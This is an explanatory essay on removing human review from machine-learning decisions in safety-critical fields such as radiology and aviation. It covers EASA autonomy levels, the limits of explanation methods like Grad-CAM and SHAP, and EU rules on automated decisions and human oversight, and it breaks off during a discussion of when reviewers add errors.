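# Human-out-of-the-loop machine learning in safety-critical domains: what it requires and why explaining individual decisions falls short

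## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

In human-out-of-the-loop machine learning, a model's decisions take effect without a person approving or watching each one. The idea is most contentious in safety-critical domains, where a wrong decision can cause death, injury or comparable harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists examples including flight control, train braking, reactor shutdown, radiation therapy machines and diagnostic imaging. Experts in such fields still commonly confirm a model's decisions. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a lack of trust in the models where errors are catastrophic, and they look for a way to build trust without an expert checking every decision.

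### One X-ray under three arrangements

Suppose a patient with a cough gets a chest X-ray, and a machine-learning model classifies the image as normal. The next step depends on how the hospital uses the model.

With a human in the loop, a person reviews the model's answer before anyone acts on it. In radiology, for example, a radiologist examines the image and signs or changes the model's report before it goes to the patient's doctor. If the model has missed a small tumour, the radiologist may catch it. This requires a radiologist to spend time on every image, including the large majority that are normal.

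With a human on the loop, the system sends each report automatically while a radiologist watches the stream of reports and can stop one. No one has to approve a report any longer, so a mistake goes through unless the radiologist notices it in time.

With the human out of the loop, the report goes to the doctor without a radiologist looking at the image. The doctor reads "normal" and tells the patient so. If there is a tumour, nobody finds it until the patient falls ill again or an audit happens to select that image.

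People keep a good deal of control over a model that reads X-rays without a human in the loop. They decide what the model is for and which cases it may handle, such as only adults or only images from certain machines. They can set a reject option, a rule by which the model refers a case to a radiologist instead of deciding it. They can also reread a random sample of the X-rays reported as normal every month and switch the model off if they find too many misses. Even with all these controls, the human is out of the loop for any X-ray the model decides by itself, because nobody approves or watches that decision.

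The same model can also have a human in the loop for some decisions and not for others. A hospital might send every suspected abnormality to a radiologist but release normal reports without a radiologist reading them. Manufacturers already sell software for releasing normal reports this way. The question of whether a human is in the loop therefore has a clear answer only for a particular kind of decision.

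### How the model learns and how it errs

Developers typically build a model like this one with supervised learning. They collect examples and pair each with the right answer, or label. Here the examples are X-rays that radiologists have already marked as normal or abnormal. A learning algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference, so nobody has to write a rule for what a tumour looks like. The examples used for this are the training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the test data, and count the model's errors on them to estimate how it will do on new cases. Inference is the use of the finished model on a new input, such as an X-ray from today's patient.

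The model can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it flags a healthy patient's X-ray as abnormal, which leads to worry and further tests. A false negative occurs when it reports a sick patient's X-ray as normal, and that patient may go untreated. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't distinguish between the two. The invented counts below show how accuracy can hide this difference. They cover 10,000 X-rays, of which 200 show serious disease.

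| | Model A | Model B | A "model" that always answers "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 120 | 198 | 0 |
| Sick, reported normal (false negatives) | 80 | 2 | 200 |
| Healthy, reported normal | 9,780 | 9,400 | 9,800 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Model A has the highest accuracy but misses 80 sick people. Model B misses only two sick people, yet it is the least accurate, below even the model in the last column, which has learned nothing. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1 in this group, so accuracy mostly measures how well a model classifies healthy patients.

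How much those misses harm patients depends on whether a radiologist checks the model's output. If the hospital releases normal reports unread, Model A sends out 9,860 of them, and 80 are wrong. Model B sends out 9,402, of which two are wrong, and passes 598 images to radiologists. If a radiologist reads every image, Model A still makes the same 80 errors, but the radiologist has a chance to catch them before they reach a patient.

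Recall, the share of sick patients that the model finds, is also not enough on its own to judge a model. It is 60% for Model A and 99% for Model B, but a model that flagged every image would score 100% and be useless. Vonderhaar and colleagues describe these problems with both accuracy and recall, and add that such measures do not capture how serious a wrong decision is.

The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and count a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates for that use. No system has zero risk. In many industries, developers set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard can be very high. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years,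 on average, before a fatal accident. A model's error rate is not directly comparable, since one wrong output seldom causes a death by itself, but the figure helps explain why a 99% test score does not satisfy people who certify aircraft.

Errors also differ in the kind of uncertainty behind them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. A faint shadow may look exactly the same on the X-rays of a sick patient and a healthy one, and no number of extra examples will help tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a model trained only on adults' chest X-rays is used on a child. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by adding children's X-rays to the training data. However, Vonderhaar and colleagues point out that a model can give a confident answer about a kind of case that was never in its training data.

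### How European aviation grades the handover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a finer scale than in, on and out of the loop. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. At level 2, it takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

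The subdivisions come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper sorts systems by authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose a course of action | Full |
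| 2A | Carries out actions automatically, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically; the user can override it upon an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts automatically, with no user involved | Not applicable |

Level 1 corresponds to the radiologist who signs every report. Level 2 mostly corresponds to the human on the loop. In one of EASA's examples, the system proceeds with an automatic landing, but the pilot can still abort it and go around. The example for Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones without following each one's decisions, and ends a drone's flight when an alert comes in. By the definition used for the X-ray, this operator is already out of the loop for every decision that raises no alert. Protection at 3A therefore depends on how reliably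 the system raises alerts, while 3B has no human to receive them.

The levels grade how much authority a system has, not how dangerous it is. EASA separately assigns each system an assurance level based on how critical it is, and said in Issue 02 that it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the highest levels of criticality. An assistant with limited authority in a critical function can therefore be harder to get approved than a more independent system in a minor one.

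Issue 02 gave guidance for levels 1 and 2 only. It distinguished 3A from 3B solely by whether an end user is present in the loop of operations, and EASA left refining that distinction to its later work on level 3. A draft of that work, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), came out on 3 June 2026 and extended the framework to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the draft's opening chapters, the distinction remains much the same, with a person in 3A who safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted, and no human involved in 3B. Also according to the essay, EASA adds two kinds of oversight for level 3: "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system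 emulates the human overseer.

The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August 2026, but EASA has not yet published a final text. On 5 December 2026, the proposed issue was still on its consultation page.

The concept paper is also not binding. EASA is writing the rules separately, and they do not yet cover level 3. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency's first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, places both the rules and Issue 03 in a phase that runs until 2027.

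Some pilots want the scale to stop well short of level 3. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, insists that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority". It cautions against rules that could appear to grant AI operational authority at the technology's current maturity. Taken literally, this position would also rule out parts of level 2.

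### The argument for trusting the data

If experts stop approving each decision, something else has to justify relying on the model. Vonderhaar and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University propose using the training data as that justification.

1. An explanation of a model's decision comes after inference and covers that one decision.
2. So an expert must still review each decision, even when an explanation comes with it.
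3. A model embodies the data that its developers trained it on.
4. So if developers can show that those data are complete, this justifies trust in the model itself, and experts can begin to withdraw from reviewing every decision.

The first premise refers to explanations such as a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model's result. If the bright patch lies over the lung and not over a label in the corner of the image, a radiologist has some reason to accept the result. But a heatmap is available only after the model has produced its result, and each new X-ray needs its own. If the model feeds another system, that system may already have received the result by the time anyone reads the explanation.

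The second premise rests on the fact that a model that used the right part of one image may not use the right part of others. A good explanation of one decision therefore doesn't justify skipping the review of the next. The paper calls instead for trust in the model itself, which it says developers have to earn during design or training.

Training data matters because a model will almost never choose a class that was missing from it, and a model trained only on sharp photographs may misclassify a vehicle blurred by motion. Filling such gaps reduces the model's epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of knowledge. The paper defines a dataset as complete when it has enough instances of each variation of the domain's characteristics. Checking this requires an independent list of what the domain contains. The paper takes this list from a domain ontology, a structured, machine-readable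 description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. It tests this approach on images of emergency road vehicles.

They also focus on the data partly because the alternatives fall short. The reject option, which refers uncertain cases to a human, does not help when the model is confident and wrong, and the referral takes time that a driver may not have. Testing a finished model under many combinations of conditions covers more cases, but it cannot ensure that the developers built the model without bias. Automatic methods can generate extra training examples, but they add a second opaque process and may still leave parts of the domain uncovered.

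The conclusion is more cautious than the numbered version suggests. Complete data, they write, give a model "the best opportunity to learn unbiased features and patterns", which may help begin the move away from human review. They also name other things that need improvement, such as the settings developers choose before training. The two halves of the argument are independent. Even if complete data turned out to be a poor substitute for expert review, premises 1 and 2 could still be right, and expert review could still be indispensable for now.

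## What does an explanation of a single decision show?

The first premise of Vonderhaar and colleagues is about explanations such as heatmaps. A radiologist might accept a result without reading the image herself because the heatmap looks sensible. Whether that is safe depends on what the heatmap is evidence of, which depends on how the software makes it.

### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for convolutional networks, a common type of image model. Such a network passes an image through layers of filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the image contains some pattern that the network has learned to pick out. The network then combines the grids into a score for each possible answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work backwards from that score:

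1. Pick an answer, such as "pneumonia", and take the network's score for it.
2. For each grid, calculate how much the score would rise if the grid's values rose slightly, and average this over the grid. The average is the grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, so that only areas that raise the score remain, and stretch the result over the image.

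The grids in these networks have only 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap marks a rough area. It doesn't show whether the network reacted to the shape or the texture of what is in that area.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simpler model that imitates the original one around a single case. It needs no access to the inside of the original model. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with different patches blanked out, and runs the original model on every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches were visible. If a patch has a large positive weight in this formula, its presence tended to raise the output.

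SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to models by treating the input features as the players and the output as the winnings. A feature's share, or Shapley value, is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

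A hypothetical model estimates the probability of pneumonia from two features, a shadow on the X-ray (A) and a fever (B). It outputs 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Adding A after B raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. SHAP credits A with the average of these gains, 0.5. B raises the output by 0.2 when added first and by 0.4 when added after A, so its credit is 0.3. The credits add up to 0.8, the difference between the output for a patient with both features and the output with neither.

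These numbers mean that the shadow contributed more to this result than the fever did, compared with a patient who has neither. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, and choosing different patients for the comparison gives different credits.

The reviewer can't tell from the numbers whether the patient has pneumonia. The reviewer also can't tell from them what the model would have done without one of the features, because quite different models can produce the same credits.

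| | Model 1 (the example) | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output with A only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Output with B only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Output with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit for A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit for B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose the thermometer was faulty and the patient has no fever. Model 1 would then output 0.5, Model 2 would stay at 0.9 and Model 3 would drop to 0.2. A reviewer who sees only the credits cannot tell which of these outputs to expect.

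### Does the explanation reflect what the model computed?

A radiologist who relies on a heatmap instead of reading the image has to assume that the heatmap reflects what the model computed and that the model is right whenever the heatmap looks sensible. If she wants to skip later images too, she also has to assume that the model will treat them the same way. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other two are true.

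Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, the general name for heatmaps of this kind, are faithful. They replaced the learned numbers in trained image models with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the model learned should then change a great deal. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels. These models could memorise the labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so their maps should differ from those of properly trained models.

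Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation produces much sharper maps, but they did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the models. Neither did the maps from combining it with Grad-CAM. Both sets of maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained model. On an X-ray, such a map could neatly trace a tumour even if the model had learned nothing about tumours.

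Later replies criticised the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version in which an image contains several objects and only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, do produce different maps when the weights are randomised. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that the lower layers of a network keep working when only the upper ones are random, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred parts of an image and measured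 how much the output changed, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient maps that pass the original test. They accept that a good map should depend on what the model learned, but they object to using this test alone to rank or discard methods.

There is no agreed replacement. One measure of faithfulness is how far the output falls when the highest-scoring features are removed. Another is how well the output is preserved when only those features are kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both among several measures that are not equivalent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such measures can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order. A hospital that asks a vendor for "faithful" explanations would therefore have to say which measure it means.

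Feature attribution also has mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as in the pneumonia example. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, users of such methods cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the case being explained. The table above shows a small version of this problem. For continuous inputs, infinitely many pairs of models have the same credits but behave in arbitrarily different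 ways close to the patient's case.

A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature, though both readings are common. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which the researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result.

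The theorem concerns guarantees across all models of a certain richness, so SHAP may still work well on a particular one, and the theorem doesn't apply to linear models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest deciding on the exact question first, then running the model many times on altered inputs. For example, to find out whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray, one can alter the watermark and see whether the output changes.

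Another criticism concerns how SHAP sets up its game. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that fixes the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, found the same fault in models that output smoothly varying numbers. The critics still want to use Shapley values, and in *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of the scores that avoids these faults.

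### Why a faithful explanation is still not enough

Suppose a model flags pneumonia because of a harmless old scar, and the heatmap highlights the scar. The heatmap correctly shows what raised the score, but the diagnosis is wrong. The radiologist can discover this only by judging the scar herself, which is the work she hoped the heatmap would save her.

For many convolutional networks, this kind of faithfulness follows from arithmetic. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that if the network averages each grid and adds up the weighted averages, the Grad-CAM map before step 4 sums to the model's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image, but it doesn't independently check whether that evidence is any good.

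A sensible heatmap for one image is weak evidence about the next, but a developer could inspect the heatmaps of a large random sample to estimate how often the model relies on the right part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, proposed a similar procedure that selects a small, varied set of cases to represent the model. However, the model's errors are what harm patients, and a developer who has the correct labels for the sample can count those errors directly.

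In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance across all cases can be at once faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining. This instability matters most when developers update a model and hope that what they learned about the old version still holds.

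Explanations also take time to compute and review. Grad-CAM takes little longer than running the model. LIME is slower because it runs the model many times for each explanation. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 runs per LIME explanation, and they computed LIME and SHAP for only some of their images because of the computation required. The slowest step, however, is likely to be human review of the result. If a model's output goes straight to a car's brakes, an explanation may help investigators afterwards but cannot stop the car from braking.

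A hospital could get around this by having software check every heatmap before the report is released. The software would send cases with odd-looking heatmaps to a radiologist and let the rest through. This would work only if odd-looking heatmaps tend to accompany wrong answers.

### Do heatmaps flag errors at a new hospital?

Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained two models on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States: DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They then tested both models on 25,554 other X-rays: 21,834 from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Panels of radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. The NIH labels came from written radiology reports and contain more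 mistakes. Each model checked each image for up to 12 findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, and made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions in total.

The models made many errors to detect. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false positives, depending on the model and the hospital.

To turn "the heatmap looks right" into a number, Chapagai and colleagues defined anatomical enrichment. They outlined the chest region on each X-ray by computer and calculated

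enrichment = (share of the heatmap inside the chest region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers).

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heatmap, the enrichment is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image makes results comparable across hospitals, since some frame the chest more tightly than others.

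They stated three hypotheses in advance:

1. Heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. False positives have less concentrated heatmaps than true positives.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

Heatmaps shifted between hospitals. For DenseNet-121, they became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For ViT-B/16, some became more concentrated and others less, so the hypothesis did not hold for that model. A hospital could perhaps use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but it couldn't tell from the shifts alone whether the decisions had become less reliable.

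The other two hypotheses concern individual errors. The table gives the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct flag above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and the cut-off for flagging a finding. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used both confidence and the agreement between the model's answers on an image and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted this detector on NIH patients, as a developer would have to before delivering the model elsewhere.

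| Model and hospital | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment clearly separated correct flags from incorrect ones in only one of the six rows, DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there confidence separated them better. Adding enrichment to the detector never helped noticeably, and the results rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any hospital.

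In Hanoi it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. At the NIH, once the detector had taken confidence into account, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so this rule was wrong there. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two hospitals, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the change to the mix of findings that the model flagged at each hospital. Refitting the detector with Hanoi's labels corrected the rule but still gave no clear improvement.

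In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags would lower that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would lower it only to 50.3%.

For a hospital that wants to release normal reports unread, missed findings matter more than false positives. Chapagai and colleagues also found that DenseNet-121's heatmaps were more concentrated when it had missed something than when there was nothing to find. One would expect this of near misses, where the evidence was strong but fell just short of the cut-off, and the model's confidence already captured most of this signal. Enrichment refitted with local labels improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford for both models, by 0.030 and 0.052, and in Hanoi for DenseNet-121, by 0.024. So heatmaps may hold some useful information, but a hospital would need its own labelled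 cases to extract it. Chapagai and colleagues think those cases are better used to adjust the model's cut-offs and confidence scores.

Enrichment is a crude measure because a heatmap over the wrong lung can score as well as one over the correct lung. A radiologist might notice things that enrichment doesn't measure, but the study did not include any human readers. Even a finer check would have to rely on maps that are often in the wrong place. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Other radiologists who marked the findings by hand hit the outlined area 88.8% of the time.

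Both models' heatmaps also passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, changing almost entirely when the last layers were randomised. Passing that test evidently doesn't make a heatmap useful for catching errors.

### What explanations do for developers

Explanations have a better record at finding faults before a model goes into use. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known example in which a model classifies online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that this accuracy came from a quirk of the dataset that would not help with real documents. The test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same quirk. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise report that Grad-CAM helped them identify bias in a dataset.

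These successes are compatible with the failures described above. A single faithful heatmap over a hospital's label is enough to show that a model sometimes uses the wrong evidence, and developers can then fix the data and retrain. A reviewer learns much less from a heatmap over the lung, because even a hundred of them cannot show that the model never uses the wrong evidence.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, show how such findings can be used in a safety case. Their example is a model that supports the decision to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator. Clinicians can check whether the features that most influence its predictions make medical sense. Another technique estimates how the model would change if developers removed a given training example. The most influential examples may be mislabeled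 or come from patient groups that the data barely cover, so experts can check these first instead of rereading the whole dataset. Explanations of this kind help find what is wrong with the training data, which Vonderhaar and colleagues consider the most important task. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety but not sufficient to assure it.

Certification experts take a similar view. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people who knew about explainable AI and certification, held between January and March 2024. The researchers found the interviewees through their own networks, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They described cases in which explanations had exposed errors in a model or helped them understand their data.

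They disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to have little influence, either because performance thresholds would be enough or because explanation methods are not robust enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted to include explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

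Two interviewees also raised the problem that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation can be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive, so either the manufacturer would have to vouch for it or the certifier would have to examine how it was produced.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead, such as a short list of rules or a points system that a doctor can add up by hand. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some places. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same point about simpler explanations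 in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They accept that explanations are useful for debugging, but want experts to verify a system's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance on that basis.

An interpretable model removes the doubt about whether the explanation reflects the computation. It also weakens the claim that an explanation covers only one decision, because when one short rule decides every case, an expert who has checked it knows something about all future cases. The rule can still be wrong for a particular patient, but the expert can often see in advance which patients it may be wrong for, such as those with a condition the rule leaves out.

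Interpretability is harder for X-rays, where the input is thousands of pixels. Jia and colleagues prefer interpretable models when such models perform about as well as black boxes, but warn that even simple types of model become hard to understand when they have too many features. Researchers are now trying to build large models that are interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and if training prepared the model for such interventions. Developers can at least check both conditions before they release a model.

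The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. A software-generated explanation of one decision by a black-box model does not justify leaving later decisions unreviewed, and often does not justify trusting even the decision it explains. The premise does not hold for interpretable models or for explanations that developers use to find and repair faults.

The second premise, that an expert must still review each decision, follows from this only if nothing else could justify relying on the model and if experts who review its decisions catch its errors.

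## Does expert review of every decision catch the model's errors?

Vonderhaar and colleagues hope that experts can eventually stop checking every decision, but they assume in their second premise that these checks are an effective safeguard for now. They also think the law has entrenched the checks. In their introduction, they write that the European Union passed a regulation requiring an explanation for any automated decision that uses personal data, and that many companies went back to human decisions as a result.

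### What European law requires

They appear to mean the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its main rule on automated decisions, Article 22, as reproduced in the DPO Centre's *Article 22*, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

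Many safety-critical decisions fall outside this rule, since braking a train, for example, is not a decision about a particular person. The rule may cover a model that reads X-rays. If a wrong "normal" report counts as a decision that significantly affects the patient, a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law to release "normal" reports unread. If a radiologist really reviews each report, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply.

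Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when collecting their data or when asked for it. Article 22 itself doesn't mention explanations.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 if that person mostly follows the machine. The same reasoning could apply to a radiologist who signs whatever the model reports.

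The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract. The court held that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. As the pneumonia example showed, Shapley values cannot generally supply this kind of explanation. The company must give any information it considers a trade secret to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

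Vonderhaar and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions if they ask, but it doesn't require one with every automated decision on personal data. Afroogh and colleagues also write that the GDPR enshrined a "right to explanation", a claim that is easier to defend since the 2025 ruling. None of this shows whether many companies went back to human decisions. Article 22 gives them a reason to, because adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside its scope, whereas adding an explanation cannot.

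Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to drop this change. The proposal was still in the legislative process in early July, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

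The EU's AI Act deals with human review more directly. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the main way this safeguard can fail.

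However, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It calls for oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exemptions for law enforcement and border control. An X-ray model that releases normal reports by itself could therefore comply with Article 14 if people can monitor and stop it.

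The article also does not specify who must prevent automation bias. It requires the provider to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but the hospital decides a radiologist's workload and how much time she has for each image. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, even if nobody measures how many errors the radiologists catch.

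The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 and the data requirements in Article 10, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The requirements do not apply directly to aviation, but the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

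The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. Someone who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and only Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure, so it does little for most of the safety-critical uses discussed here. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, a date the 2026 regulation did not change. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what effect the right will have before then.

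### When review does more good than harm

Reviewers can make a model's decisions worse as well as better. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 60 of the errors. She also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 99 new errors. There are now 40 + 99 = 139 errors, 39 more than without review.

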